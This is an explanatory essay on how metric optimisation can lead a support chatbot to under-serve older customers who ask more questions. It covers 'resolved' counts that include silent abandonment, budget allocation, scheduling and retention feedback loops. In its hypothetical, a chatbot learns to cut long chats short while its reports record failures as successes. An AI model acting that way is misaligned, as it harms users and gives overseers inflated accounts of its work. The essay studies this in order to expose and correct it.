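# Unintended unfairness from optimisation: a chatbot that under-serves older users because they ask more questions

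## The chatbot example and the three things it assumes

Unintended unfairness from optimisation occurs when a system does well on a total or an average but serves one group worse, although nobody intended this and no rule mentions the group. It can occur wherever a single number summarises the results of many people, including in advertising, health care and software that answers questions. A customer-support chatbot is a convenient example because it is simple.

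A hypothetical broadband company has such a chatbot on its website. Its engineers reward the chatbot for solved problems, adjusting it to solve as many customers' problems as possible on a fixed monthly budget. A 34-year-old man asks why his bill has gone up, and the chatbot replies that a discount has run out. He asks how to renew it, gets an answer, and leaves after two turns (a turn is one user message and the chatbot's reply).

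A 74-year-old woman asks the same thing. She also wants to know which line of the bill shows the discount, whether last month's bill was wrong too, and whether "renew" means signing a new contract. The first reply she gets is as full as the one he got. By her fourth question, the replies are one sentence long. The next is a link to a help page she has already read, followed by "Did that answer your question?" She does not write back, the chat closes, and the company records her problem as solved.

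Nobody at the company decided on any of this, and nobody there is likely to find out. The woman cannot compare her replies with the man's because she sees only her own chat, and the company relies on reports that would not usually show her problem. The question that ended her chat comes from Copilot Studio, a Microsoft product for building chatbots, which counts a session as resolved if the user answers "Yes" or does not answer. Microsoft's *Bot dashboard* describes a reporting screen that counts conversations abandoned midway together with solved ones as "deflected", meaning that they never reached a human. The screen's standard filters include duration, channel, queue and staff member but not age, though a company may add its own.

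Intercom, which sells a support chatbot named Fin, has similar rules. Sher explains in *Fin AI Agent outcomes* that Intercom counts an "assumed resolution" when a customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help. This includes frustrated customers, unless Fin detects the frustration and hands the chat to a person. Intercom takes the resolution back if the customer later returns to the same conversation. A post on the company's user forum, *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026), points out that this correction misses someone who gives up on the chat and then phones, or sends an e-mail three days later, so the chat stays recorded as a success.

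An ordinary check for bias would probably miss her as well, because the broadband chatbot has never written anything unkind about old people. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2023) observed in *Bias and Fairness in Chatbots* that earlier papers on general chatbots had examined only narrow aspects of bias, such as gender bias and stereotypes.

### Objectives, averages and proxies

An objective is the quantity that engineers build a system to make as large as possible (or as small as possible, if the quantity is a cost). An aggregate objective is a single total or average, taken over all users. Real support chatbots answer to figures of this kind. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, set out the conditions under which a new model may replace the old one in the customer service of Keeta, the food-delivery business of the Chinese company Meituan. Write Q for expected service quality, H for the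 rate of serious rule violations and K for the average cost of serving one interaction. The new model must satisfy

Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − δ, H(new) ≤ H(old), K(new) < K(old),

where δ is a small loss of quality that the company will tolerate. Keeta's team demands the first two conditions separately in every "operating context", which sounds like a safeguard for minorities among the customers. But a context here is a set of procedures, tools and instructions. A model could meet all three conditions while it served some group of customers worse than before, provided that others made up the difference.

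Suppose the broadband chatbot talks to 900 younger and 100 older customers in a week, and solves the problems of 90% of the younger customers and 60% of the older ones. That is 810 plus 60 customers, or 87% overall. The engineers then switch to a brisker style, which the younger customers like but some older customers can't follow. With the same number of customers in each group, the chatbot now solves the problems of 93% of the younger customers and 45% of the older ones. That is 837 plus 45, or 88.2% overall. The figure that the managers watch in the weekly report has improved, although 15 fewer older customers got help.

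Engineers can protect a group from this once they have thought of that group. When Jiang and colleagues picked conversations for the first round of training, one type of request made up 37.8% of an early sample, and it would have made up the same share of the training data if they had copied the traffic. Instead, they balanced the data across regions and types of request as evenly as the supply of conversations allowed, but they did not balance it by age.

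The remaining term, "proxy", has two senses. A proxy can be something measurable that stands in for what matters, as a customer's silence stands in for satisfaction. It can also be a neutral trait that tracks membership of a group, as the number of questions in a chat may track age. Both kinds appear in the woman's chat. The chatbot cut her short because she asked many questions, a trait that goes with being old, and the company counted the chat as a success because of her silence, which didn't show that she was satisfied.

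### How companies score a support chatbot

Companies judge chatbots mainly by the share of problems resolved, handling time, cost per conversation and customer satisfaction ratings. A long conversation affects these measures in very different ways.

Handling time measures only the length of a conversation, so every extra question makes it worse. Microsoft's dashboard shows it as the average number of minutes a customer spends with the chatbot. Researchers often count turns instead. *Towards Proactive Information Probing* (2026), which concerns chatbots that gather information from customers while serving them, treats a lower average number of turns per session as better because short sessions spare the user effort. That is surely right for most users, but when a customer needs eight questions to understand her bill, each one worsens the score even though it helps her.

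Cost per conversation also rises with length, because the companies that supply the models charge by use. Microsoft charges two credits for each answer that a model generates, and according to Microsoft's *Copilot Credits* a credit costs one cent, so a chat with two such answers costs four cents and a chat with ten costs twenty. Where the supplier charges by the amount of text, cost can grow faster than the number of questions. OpenAI bills all the earlier input in a linked conversation again at each new turn. If every turn adds the same amount of text, a two-turn chat sends 1 + 2 = 3 units of it to the model, while a ten-turn chat sends 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55, about eighteen times as much input for five times the turns. In practice, discounts for repeated text reduce the difference in cost. For one of its voice services, OpenAI charges by the second, including when both sides are silent, for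 instance while a customer looks for her bill.

The share of problems resolved does not depend directly on the length of the conversation. Intercom's listed price is a flat $0.99 for each conversation Fin resolves, however many questions the customer asks. Length can still matter indirectly. Sher cites follow-up questions as a sign that the issue is not yet resolved, so each one keeps the matter open and gives the chat another chance to end badly. Satisfaction ratings could even favour a chatbot that keeps answering questions, if the customers who asked them fill in the survey, since Microsoft's average covers only people who respond.

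A fifth figure, the deflection rate, hardly depends on conversation length. Zendesk, another seller of support software, counts a conversation as deflected if it doesn't reach a human, even if it ends with the chatbot's default reply. Managers choose among these figures, and Salesforce, which also sells such software, acknowledges that executives have historically watched cost per contact and deflection, two measures that reward a company for handling less.

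### The three assumptions

The story of the woman and her bill depends on three assumptions, any one of which could be false even if the other two are true.

1. Older users ask more questions.
2. Extra questions count against the objective.
3. The system can respond by serving those users less.

The example assumes that older users of a particular service ask more questions on average, though some may ask few. This could be false at a company whose less confident older customers all telephone, leaving only the practised ones in the chat. Studies of older users would have to establish whether it holds in general. The mechanism is also not specific to age, since a newcomer to the country who asked as many questions would get the same short replies.

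Whether extra questions count against the objective depends on what the company includes in it. *Customer Service Operations* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a support centre in which the chatbot's time costs almost nothing, so the chatbot uses all its available attempts before passing the customer to an expert. An older user with ten questions would not be harmed in that model. Microsoft does charge for generated answers, but ten of them cost twenty cents, whereas it puts a call to a human representative at around $5 to $10. A company that counted all its costs, including the call that follows a failed chat, would often want its chatbot to keep trying for longer. The objective favours cutting chats short when it includes the cost of the chat but not the cost of the call, or when the chatbot shares a tight budget of time or computing among many customers. OpenAI advises companies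 to compare the cost per successful task, including failed attempts and retries, which is a better measure than cost per conversation but would still count the woman as an expensive customer.

A second team at Meituan shows how far a company's attitude to long chats can differ from its formula. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, criticise earlier systems for ignoring "false successes", by which they mean problems solved at excessive expense, and they give "protracted dialogue" as an example of the expense. Their own training signal for each turn is, in outline,

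satisfaction at the end of the chat + conduct score for the turn − λ × (1 if the chatbot took a costly action, otherwise 0),

where λ is a penalty that rises when average spending goes over budget. In their experiments the costly action is handing out a voucher. A long conversation with no voucher therefore loses nothing through the penalty, whatever its designers think of long conversations. To learn whether extra questions count, one has to read the formula.

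Even if they do count, the system needs some way to act on it, and there are at least three.

The simplest is a fixed limit. Gao and colleagues end any conversation that reaches 15 rounds. Intercom's system automatically closes a chat if the customer takes too long to answer a clarifying question from Fin, which is harder on slow typists. OpenAI lets companies cap how much of a conversation its voice models receive at each turn, and recommends a lower cap to save money. Once a chat exceeds the cap, the oldest messages drop out, so by a customer's eighth question the model may no longer have the first.

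A routing rule sends certain conversations elsewhere. Microsoft's dashboard has separate categories for handovers that the chatbot's designer set up in advance and handovers after too many failed attempts. The customer gains if the handover leads to a helpful person, but the rule does harm if it leads to a help page or to a cheaper model that follows instructions less well.

The third way is a habit the chatbot learns in training, and it leaves the least trace. Gao and colleagues use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes several attempts at a conversation, a formula scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose the formula did penalise length. If quick endings then scored better whenever a customer had already asked five questions, the model would learn to end conversations quickly at that point. No engineer would have written that rule, so nobody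 could find it by reading the code.

A fixed limit, a routing rule and a learned habit can all work without the customer's date of birth. The limit is the same for everyone but affects only customers who reach it. The rule and the habit can depend on how many questions the customer has asked so far.

### Explicit, direct and indirect discrimination

Explicit discrimination means a person or rule singles out a group by its defining trait and treats it worse. The broadband company would do this if it told the chatbot to keep answers short for customers over 65. In UK and EU law, direct discrimination is worse treatment because of a protected trait such as age. Citizens Advice's *Indirect discrimination* gives the example of a hotel that turns someone away for being gay. Indirect discrimination is the use of a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a disadvantage without adequate justification.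 The closest US doctrine is disparate impact.

Britain's *Equality Act 2010* (2010) describes a "provision, criterion or practice" that applies to others as well and puts people who share the trait at "a particular disadvantage". That description does not include intention, and Acas, the public body that advises British workplaces, warns that people may discriminate in this way without meaning to. The broadband company's conduct looks closest to indirect discrimination because it involves a neutral target and no instruction about age.

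### Which evidence bears on which assumption

Studies of older users and records of real conversations broken down by age can show whether older people ask more questions. Evidence on whether the extra questions count against a chatbot comes mostly from documents such as price lists, definitions of "resolved" and training formulas. If the questions do count against it, researchers can use a numerical model to calculate the consequences.

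Researchers have to observe how a system behaves to find out whether it responds by serving some people less. They can experiment on language models in the laboratory, audit deployed services from outside, or test a chatbot with simulated users, which are language models that play the customer. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) uses three simulated customers: one who bundles several questions together, one who doubts their own account of the facts, and a neutral one for comparison. Such a test can show how a chatbot treats people who ask a lot of questions, but not how many of those people are old.

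If all three assumptions are true, moral argument and case law are relevant to what the result should be called and who is accountable for it, but they can't establish whether the assumptions are true.

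## Why maximising the number of problems solved can leave older users behind

A small numerical model can show how far older customers fall behind when they ask more questions and the questions use up a limited resource. The numbers below are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

### Four ways to share 2,000 answers

In one week, 1,000 customers bring a problem to the broadband company's chatbot, 800 of them younger and 200 older. The company's budget pays for 2,000 answers. Short askers need two answers to solve their problem and long askers need six. Anyone who gets fewer than they need leaves with the problem unsolved. Among the younger customers 10% are long askers, and among the older ones 60% are. That makes 800 short askers (720 younger, 80 older) and 200 long askers (80 younger, 120 older). Serving all of them would take 800 × 2 + 200 × 6 = 2,800 answers, which is 800 more than the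 budget covers, so some customers' problems will go unsolved.

It could choose among these policies:

- Two-answer limit: every customer gets two answers, and then the chat closes.
- Cheapest first: the company knows how many answers each customer needs. It serves all the short askers, then picks long askers at random until the answers run out.
- Age forecast: the company knows only each customer's age. It starts with the age group that costs less on average and finishes every chat it begins.
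- Lottery: the company picks customers at random and finishes every chat it begins.

| Policy | Where the 2,000 answers go | Younger customers' problems solved (of 800) | Older customers' problems solved (of 200) | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-answer limit | 1,000 × 2 | 720 (90%) | 80 (40%) | 800 |
| Cheapest first | 800 × 2 + 66.7 × 6 | 720 + 26.7 = 746.7 (93%) | 80 + 40 = 120 (60%) | 866.7 |
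| Age forecast | 800 × 2.4 + 18.2 × 4.4 | 800 (100%) | 18.2 (9%) | 818.2 |
| Lottery | 714.3 × 2.8 | 571.4 (71%) | 142.9 (71%) | 714.3 |

(Fractions of a customer are averages over many such weeks.)

No policy can solve more problems with 2,000 answers than serving the customers who need the fewest answers first. The short askers use 1,600 answers, and the other 400 are enough for 66.7 long askers, or a third of them. A long asker has the same one-in-three chance of getting their problem solved at 34 as at 74. Older customers are still 33 percentage points less likely than younger ones to have their problems solved, because more of them are long askers.

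The age forecast disadvantages older customers much more. A younger customer needs 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 6 = 2.4 answers on average and an older one needs 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 6 = 4.4, so the company serves the younger customers first. They use 1,920 answers, and the remaining 80 cover about 18 older customers. An older customer with a two-answer question has a 9% chance of help, while a younger customer with a six-answer question is certain to get it. Economists call this statistical discrimination, which means using membership of a group to predict something about an individual and treating the individual accordingly.

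If a company that can't foresee anyone's needs tried to avoid this by starting every chat to find out who is a long asker, it would use its whole budget, because finding out takes two answers per customer. It would end up with the two-answer limit and 800 solved problems. Forecasting by age solves 18 more, because it helps 80 more younger customers and 62 fewer older ones. The company also wouldn't gain by dropping younger long askers once it had identified them. After two answers, such a customer needs four more, whereas a new older customer needs 4.4 on average, so a company that counts solved problems finishes the younger customer's chat first.

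The lottery closes the gap, but compared with cheapest first, it helps 175 fewer younger customers and only 23 more older ones. Whether that is fairer is a moral question that we can't answer with arithmetic.

The model proves that a company can leave older customers far behind by maximising a total, without any prejudice in the objective or in the people who chose it. It can't prove that any company does so, because the gap in the results comes from assuming that 10% of younger customers and 60% of older customers are long askers. If 20% of each group were long askers, serving everyone would still take 2,800 answers, but both groups would do equally well under the limit, cheapest first and the lottery, and a forecast by age would be useless. If the two shares were swapped, the younger customers would fall behind.

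### The rule behind the numbers: benefit per unit of cost

Cheapest first is one case of a general rule. Suppose that solving customer i's problem is worth bᵢ and takes cᵢ answers, that the budget is B answers, and that xᵢ is the chance that the company serves customer i. The company's task is to

maximise Σ bᵢxᵢ, subject to Σ cᵢxᵢ ≤ B and 0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1.

If the company serves customer i while turning away customer j, whose ratio of benefit to cost is higher, then moving one answer's worth of budget from i to j loses bᵢ/cᵢ and gains bⱼ/cⱼ, so the total rises. The total is therefore highest when the company serves customers in descending order of b/c until the budget runs out.

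The cut-off λ is the value of bᵢ/cᵢ at the point on the list where the budget runs out. Customers with bᵢ/cᵢ > λ get help, or equivalently, those for whom bᵢ − λcᵢ is positive. Each answer a customer needs lowers this difference by λ, which is the amount one extra answer would add to the total. In the example, every solved problem is worth 1, so the ratio is 1/2 for short askers and 1/6 for long askers. The budget runs out among the long askers, so λ is 1/6, meaning that six more answers would solve one more problem. The formula has no term for age, but a group whose problems usually take more answers will rank lower on the list.

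Researchers already use this rule to divide computing power among questions for language models. In *Learning How Hard to Think*, Damani, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) let a model make several attempts at a question and keep the best one. A small predictor estimates how much another attempt would help each question, and the next attempt goes to the question with the largest predicted gain. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then after k attempts the expected gain from one more is p(1 − p)ᵏ.

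Successive attempts at an easy question with p = 0.8 bring gains of 0.8, 0.16, 0.032 and so on, while those at a hard one with p = 0.1 bring 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on. If only two attempts are available, both go to the easy question, because even its second attempt (0.16) is worth more than the hard question's first (0.1). If there are more, the next eleven all go to the hard question. Hard questions therefore lose out under a small budget but are favoured under a large one. Damani and colleagues found this pattern in experiments on mathematics and programming. At the lowest budget, most of the computing went to questions that the predictor rated easy or medium, and at the highest, most went to hard ones.

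The programming experiments also allowed the system to skip some questions and return a default reply such as "I don't know". The model could not solve half of those problems anyway. For ordinary chat, every question had to get at least one attempt, and the optimised allocation saved at most 10% of the computing on the full set of conversations, so an equal split did nearly as well. This is somewhat reassuring about chatbots because it suggests that neglecting some users may bring little gain, though the experiment covered attempts at single replies, not whole support conversations.

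Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, use the price λ explicitly. For each question they choose the number of attempts that maximises

expected accuracy − λ × cost,

and they adjust λ until average spending meets the budget. On competition mathematics, with an average of at most three attempts per question, one of their models got 55.4% right, against 51.5% when they spread the attempts at random. They describe the best strategy as one that avoids spending on "intractable" questions.

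Zhai and colleagues apply this to new questions by training a classifier on 16 easily computed features, including a question's length, number of sentences and question marks. Like the age forecast above, the classifier predicts need, but it doesn't use age. If older customers write longer messages with more question marks, such a classifier would still partly sort people by age. It might then give older customers more computing or less, depending on how much the extra computing helped and how tight the budget was. *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute* (2025) instead divides the budget without knowing in advance how hard each question is. It also aims to maximise an aggregate measure, the fraction of questions answered correctly.

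All of this assumes that the benefit in the formula is the real benefit. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the problem of sharing one pool of computing across many questions, and warns that errors in checking can make the measured benefit diverge from correctness. In the chatbot example, the divergence could be large. Suppose the company counts silence as success, as Microsoft's chatbot product does, and every long asker gives up silently after two answers. The two-answer limit would then score 1,000 solved problems out of 1,000 and beat cheapest first on the weekly report, even though it helps 67 fewer people.

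### When the gap closes or reverses

More capacity closes the gap between older and younger customers when the chatbot starts with the problems that need the fewest answers. If it can give B answers, where B is between 1,600 and 2,800, the share of older customers who get help is 40% + 60% × (B − 1,600)/1,200. At 2,400 answers, 80% of older customers and 97% of younger ones get help. At 2,800, everyone does, and λ falls to zero because an extra answer would no longer solve anything.

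The two-answer limit doesn't relax in this way. With a budget of 2,800 answers, it would leave 800 unused and still turn away 120 older customers. A company that set the limit when its budget was smaller and forgot about it would be neglecting those customers for no benefit, and would have to lift the limit to maximise the number of problems solved.

The gap also depends on what the company counts. If it counts answers given instead of problems solved, all four policies tie at 2,000 answers, and this objective gives the company no reason to prefer short askers. Now suppose each chat begins with an identity check that uses as much capacity as one answer. A short asker then gets two answers for three units of capacity, and a long asker gets six answers for seven. The company would favour long askers, but it would also have a reason to drag out their chats.

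A similar mismatch occurs in the software that runs language models. According to *Observation, Not Prediction* (2026), which concerns AI agents that work through many steps, serving systems usually try to speed up each turn, even though the user is waiting for the result of the whole conversation. The paper proposes scheduling whole conversations instead of individual turns.

The company could also give more weight to older customers' problems. If it knows what each customer needs, the results are as follows.

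| Weight of an older customer's problem (a younger customer's counts as 1) | Younger customers helped | Older customers helped | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (long askers picked at random) | 93% | 60% | 867 |
| Between 1 and 3 | 90% | 73% | 867 |
| Exactly 3 (one of several tied results) | 83% | 83% | 829 |
| Above 3 | 70% | 100% | 760 |

The first step does not reduce the number of problems the company solves. Helping an older long asker takes the same resources as helping a younger one, so any weight above 1 breaks the tie in favour of the older customer. After that, helping another older long asker means turning away three younger short askers, which is better by the company's measure only if the weight is above 3.

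At exactly 3, a range of results are equally good for the company, including one that serves 83% of each group. A max-min objective, which maximises the result for the worst-served group instead of the average, would pick that one. This solves about 114 more problems than the lottery and closes the same gap, but the company needs to know everyone's age as well as their needs, and all 80 younger long askers go without help.

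Weighting older customers' problems more heavily is a cruder tool when the company has only the age forecast and finishes every chat it starts. It changes nothing until an older customer's problem counts for more than 4.4/2.4 = 1.83 times a younger customer's. Above that threshold, the ranking reverses completely. Every older customer gets help, along with 58% of the younger ones, and the total number of problems solved drops to 667.

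### Short jobs first

A queue raises the same problem even if the company eventually serves everybody. Suppose one customer needs one minute of an adviser's time and another needs five, so the adviser works for six minutes in either order. If the adviser takes the shorter request first, the customers finish after 1 and 6 minutes, a mean of 3.5, compared with 5 and 6 minutes, a mean of 5.5, if the longer request goes first.

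The general rule is called shortest-job-first, and lecture slides from the University of Illinois use what they call an exchange argument to prove that it minimises total waiting time. If a long job of L minutes is directly ahead of a short one of S minutes, swapping them makes the short job finish L minutes earlier and the long one S minutes later, without changing when any other job finishes. The swap saves L − S minutes in total (here 4 minutes over two customers, or 2 on the mean). Repeating such swaps puts the jobs in order from shortest to longest. The argument only holds if all the jobs are present at the start and their lengths are known.

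*Scheduling*, a chapter of the Arpaci-Dusseaus' textbook on operating systems, gives a starker example. Three jobs take 100, 10 and 10 seconds. The mean time to completion is 110 seconds if the long job runs first, but 50 if it runs last. The chapter compares running the shortest jobs first to a supermarket queue for ten items or fewer, and notes that performance and fairness often conflict in scheduling.

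In these examples, the long job is delayed only slightly. The five-minute customer waits one extra minute so that the one-minute customer can finish five minutes sooner, which many people would consider polite. But if a new one-minute customer joins the queue every minute, the five-minute customer never gets a turn, a problem computer scientists call starvation.

*Clairvoyant* (2026) applies shortest-job-first to a language model by predicting which requests will be long. Because the pure rule starves long requests when short ones keep arriving, it adds a waiting limit, after which the request that has waited longest goes to the front. With the recommended limit, the 95th-percentile delay for long requests rises by less than 20%. Another remedy is "ageing", in which a request gains priority as it waits. *Fairness-Aware and Latency-Controllable Scheduling for Chunked-Prefill LLM Serving* (2026)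 lets the operator set how quickly priority rises, to balance speed for short requests against progress for long ones.

The way a scheduler estimates the length of a request could affect older users, because they ask more questions. *Multi-Layer Scheduling for MoE-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a scheduler that puts requests with shorter prompts (the text that goes into the model) first and promotes any request that has waited too long. The prompt usually includes the earlier turns of the chat, so a customer's eighth question would have a longer prompt than her first. It would queue behind other people's opening questions until it had waited long enough to be promoted.

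There is good evidence that the harm from such rules can be small. In *Analysis of SRPT Scheduling*, Bansal and Harchol-Balter (2001) compared a close relative of shortest-job-first, which always works on the job with the least time remaining, with a policy that splits the processor evenly among all jobs present. They found the unfairness to large jobs "surprisingly small". Their analysis emphasises workloads in which a few enormous jobs make up much of the work, so the finding may not apply when some chats take two answers and others take six.

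*Beyond Prediction* (2026) reports a newer test that is closer to the chatbot's situation. A language model system ran at about 99% of capacity, with 90% of requests short and 10% long. None of the schedulers starved the long requests, meaning that those arriving later did no worse than earlier ones. So starvation requires a real shortage of capacity, as does the gap that appears when the requests needing the least work are served first. Even without starvation, long requests can wait longer than short ones every time, and some customers will leave before their turn comes.

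### How language-model services share their capacity

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first processes the prompt, many tokens at a time, and then produces the reply one token at a time. The software handles many requests together in a batch to make good use of expensive chips. *Efficiency and Cost Alignment in Batched LLM Serving via Resource-Fair Scheduling* (Yao and Zhou, 2026) describes continuous batching as the default in modern systems. Under continuous batching, a new request can join as soon as another finishes, so the software has to decide repeatedly which waiting request goes next.

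A server running a language model mostly handles requests in the order they arrive. This is the default in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, and in SGLang, a similar program, according to its list of settings, *Model and tokenizer*. *Justitia* (2025) attributes the rule's popularity to the difficulty that nobody knows in advance how long a reply will be. An older customer with a long chat therefore usually keeps her place in the server's queue, though some systems depart from usual practice and put short requests first.

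According to NVIDIA's *Priority Scheduling*, the company's Dynamo software also takes requests in order of arrival by default, but operators can switch to "weighted shortest processing time". This is the benefit-per-cost rule for queues, which ranks each job by its weight divided by the time it needs. In the example with the adviser, the five-minute job would go first only if it counted for more than five times as much as the one-minute job. Dynamo also lets a client mark some requests as more important than others, so a company could move older customers up the queue. These settings affect the order only when requests are waiting.

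Under first come, first served, one client can flood the service and slow everybody else down, so many providers limit the number of requests per minute. Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models*, point out that such a limit holds a client back even when the machines are idle, much like the two-answer limit in a week with answers to spare. The limit can also interrupt an interaction that needs more than one call to a model, leaving the user with no reply at all. Khan, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Ensuring Fair LLM Serving Amid Diverse Applications*, examined a day of traffic on Microsoft's Copilot and found that about 27% of requests belonged to such interactions.

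A person typing questions about her bill is unlikely to hit a limit of this kind. In Khan and colleagues' data, 99% of users sent fewer than 100 requests a minute, while the heaviest users sent up to about 10,000, which only software could do.

Sheng and colleagues proposed dividing the computing itself into fair shares. Their scheduler keeps a running count for each client, and the service that a client has received is

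W = w_p × (input tokens processed) + w_q × (output tokens produced),

where w_p and w_q are weights, with output normally weighted more heavily because it is costlier to produce. Whenever there is room in the batch, the next request comes from the waiting client with the lowest count. Clients can't save up credit, because the scheduler raises the count of anyone who returns after a quiet spell to the level of the others. If two clients both have requests waiting throughout some period, the difference between the service they receive stays below a fixed bound, however long the period lasts. A client who sends too many requests gets no more than this share, but no less either.

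But equal shares of computing do not mean equal help, because people need different amounts. Khan and colleagues give the example of two applications whose requests average 10 and 50 tokens. If a user of each receives 5 tokens of processing, an average request is half done in the first application and a tenth done in the second. Similarly, dividing the broadband company's 2,000 answers equally among its 1,000 customers gives them two each. This is the same as the two-answer limit, and it solves the problems of 90% of the younger customers and 40% of the older ones.

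Khan and colleagues respond by weighting each application's service according to its typical requests, so that users of an application with long requests don't look over-served. But everyone who uses the broadband chatbot would have the same weight, because the weight depends only on the application. To even out the help those customers get, the company would have to estimate what each of them needs.

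Researchers in this field disagree about what "equal" means. *Equinox* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that users who receive the same number of tokens can wait for very different lengths of time, depending on whether the tokens come in many short requests or a few long ones. Its scheduler combines tokens and waiting time with measures of how efficiently the machines are running. This is closer to what a customer notices, but waiting time doesn't measure whether the reply solved her problem.

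Yao and Zhou aim to protect short requests. The time a batch takes to produce its next token depends largely on the request with the most text in memory, so a short request slows down when it shares a batch with a long one. They propose batching together only requests that have reached a similar length. They call this "resource fairness" and explicitly distinguish it from fairness between individuals or groups. An engineer could make a service fairer in their sense without helping a customer who needs six answers.

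When the broadband company rents a model from a provider, the provider's scheduler normally treats the whole company as one client. Giving that client a fair share protects it from other companies. How much of the share reaches the 74-year-old woman depends on the limits, routing rules and training the company has chosen for its chatbot.

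## How a small gap grows when badly served users leave

The calculations so far have covered one week at a time. But a customer whose chat ends badly may never open another, and if the company later retrains its chatbot on recent conversations, none of them will be hers. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled what happens when this repeats. In what they call "disparity amplification", a group that gets slightly worse service loses users, so it counts for less when the company next trains the system, and its service gets worse again.

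Their model runs in rounds, which could be weeks or months. In each round:

1. Every user belongs to a group, though the company may not know which. Each use of the system gives the user a loss, a number that is higher the worse the system did. A group's average loss is its risk, R.
2. Some users stay for the next round. A retention function ν converts a group's risk into the share who stay, and a higher risk always means lower retention.
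3. New users arrive, b of them in each group.
4. The company retrains the system to minimise the average loss of everyone who is now using it.

A group with n users in this round will therefore have

n × ν(R) + b

users in the next. If retention stays the same, the group stops growing once the users it loses, n(1 − ν), equal the new arrivals. Its steady size is

n = b / (1 − ν).

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 younger and 100 older customers try the broadband chatbot for the first time in each round. Retention and satisfaction (on a scale from 0 to 1) are both 0.9 for younger customers and 0.6 for older ones. For now, the company doesn't retrain the chatbot.

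| Round | Younger users | Older users | Older users' share | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 50% | 0.75 |
| 1 | 190 | 160 | 46% | 0.76 |
| 5 | 469 | 238 | 34% | 0.80 |
| 10 | 686 | 249 | 27% | 0.82 |
| Steady state | 1,000 | 250 | 20% | 0.84 |

Nobody gets better service, but average satisfaction rises from 0.75 to 0.84 because the dissatisfied customers have left and the average no longer includes them. Nobody would worry about the headcounts either, since both groups grow.

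A much smaller gap in retention can still matter, especially when most users stay. Groups with retention of 0.95 and 0.90 would settle at 2,000 and 1,000 users. An audit of current users could miss the 1,000 more that the second group would have had with the first group's retention. *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025), which models groups that grow or shrink with the accuracy of the predictions they receive, draws attention to the need to ask "which groups will remain to be observed" as well as whether the observed groups get equal treatment.

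### Why an equal start can drift

In the table, each group's service stays the same. Retraining adds the second half of the loop and can make two groups diverge even if they start with equal numbers and equal service.

In Hashimoto and colleagues' simplest example, two groups are at −1 and +1 on a line, and a system must choose one point for everybody. For the chatbot, the line could be explanation style, from very brisk (−1, which all younger users prefer) to every step spelled out (+1, which all older users prefer). A user's loss is the squared distance between the chatbot's style and the one they prefer, and the share of users who stay is e^(−loss).

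The style that minimises the average loss is the average of everyone's preferences. When the groups are the same size, that average is 0, everyone has a loss of 1, and 37% of each group stays. If equal numbers of newcomers keep joining each group, this balance can continue.

Suppose that by chance 51% of the users in one round are younger. The best style moves to −0.02, which lowers the younger users' loss to 0.96 and raises the older users' to 1.04. The chatbot then retains 38.3% of younger users and 35.3% of older ones, so the younger share rises to about 51.1% in the next round. While the imbalance is small, it grows by a factor of about 1.1 each round. Eventually the style approaches −1. Younger users then have almost no loss and hardly ever leave, while older users have a loss of nearly 4 and only about 2% of them stay. Meanwhile, the average loss, which the company is trying to minimise,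 falls from 1 towards 0.

Hashimoto and colleagues derived a general test for this. For two groups of equal size and equal risk R, the balance is unstable if

sensitivity of the losses > 2 × (1 − ν(R)) / |ν′(R)|.

The left side measures how much the groups' losses move when their shares change. In the example, changing the style alters one group's loss at a rate of 2 and the other's at −2. The squares of these rates add up to 8, and dividing by the curvature of the loss, which is 2, gives 4. The right side measures how strongly the flow of users resists a change in their losses, which here is 2 × (1 − 0.37)/0.37, or about 3.4. Since 4 is larger than 3.4, any small imbalance grows.

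In this example, the drift happens only if users stay long enough for an imbalance to build up. If users were quicker to leave, so that the share who stayed was e^(−2 × loss), the right side would be about 6.4 and the balance would be stable. Only 14% of users would stay for another round, and the evenly balanced newcomers would outweigh any chance imbalance among those who stayed.

If the loss is the plain distance instead of its square, no retention function can keep the balance, because the best style jumps to −1 as soon as younger users are in the majority.

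Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated a system that sorts cases into two classes for two groups of users. Each group started with 1,000 users and had 1,000 arrivals per round. The system was about equally accurate for both groups at first, but in most runs one group's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. In their illustrative run, that group supplied almost none of the data by round 500. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes a similar loop in content recommendation services. In its simulation, a balanced population becomes skewed even though a newcomer immediately replaces every user who leaves.

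### Training on the worst-served cases

Hashimoto and colleagues propose to stop the drift by changing what the system minimises. Their method, distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), gives extra weight to cases with high losses. Imagine an opponent who may count some users more and others less, within a limit, to make the average loss look as bad as possible. DRO trains the system to minimise this worst reweighted average:

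minimise the maximum of E_Q[loss], over all reweightings Q with D(Q, P) ≤ r.

P is the actual data, E_Q is the average under the new weights, and D (the chi-squared divergence) measures how far the new weights are from the original ones.

The company can set the limit r without knowing which group anyone belongs to. It only has to choose the share α of the smallest group it wants to protect, which gives r = (1/α − 1)². If α is 20%, the opponent can count every member of a group of that size five times and everyone else zero times. The worst reweighted average is therefore at least as high as that group's risk, so lowering that average lowers the upper bound on the group's risk. This works for older users, speakers of a dialect, or a group nobody has thought of.

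In practice, DRO uses a threshold η. It leaves out users whose loss is below η and minimises the squared excess for the rest. With η at 0.5, a user with a loss of 0.4 contributes nothing, one with 0.7 contributes 0.04, and one with 0.9 contributes 0.16. If the loss in the example on the line is plain distance and the minority is 10% of users, ordinary training picks the majority's position, about −1, while DRO picks a point close to 0. In the simulation with two classes, DRO kept the minority's accuracy at about 0.8.

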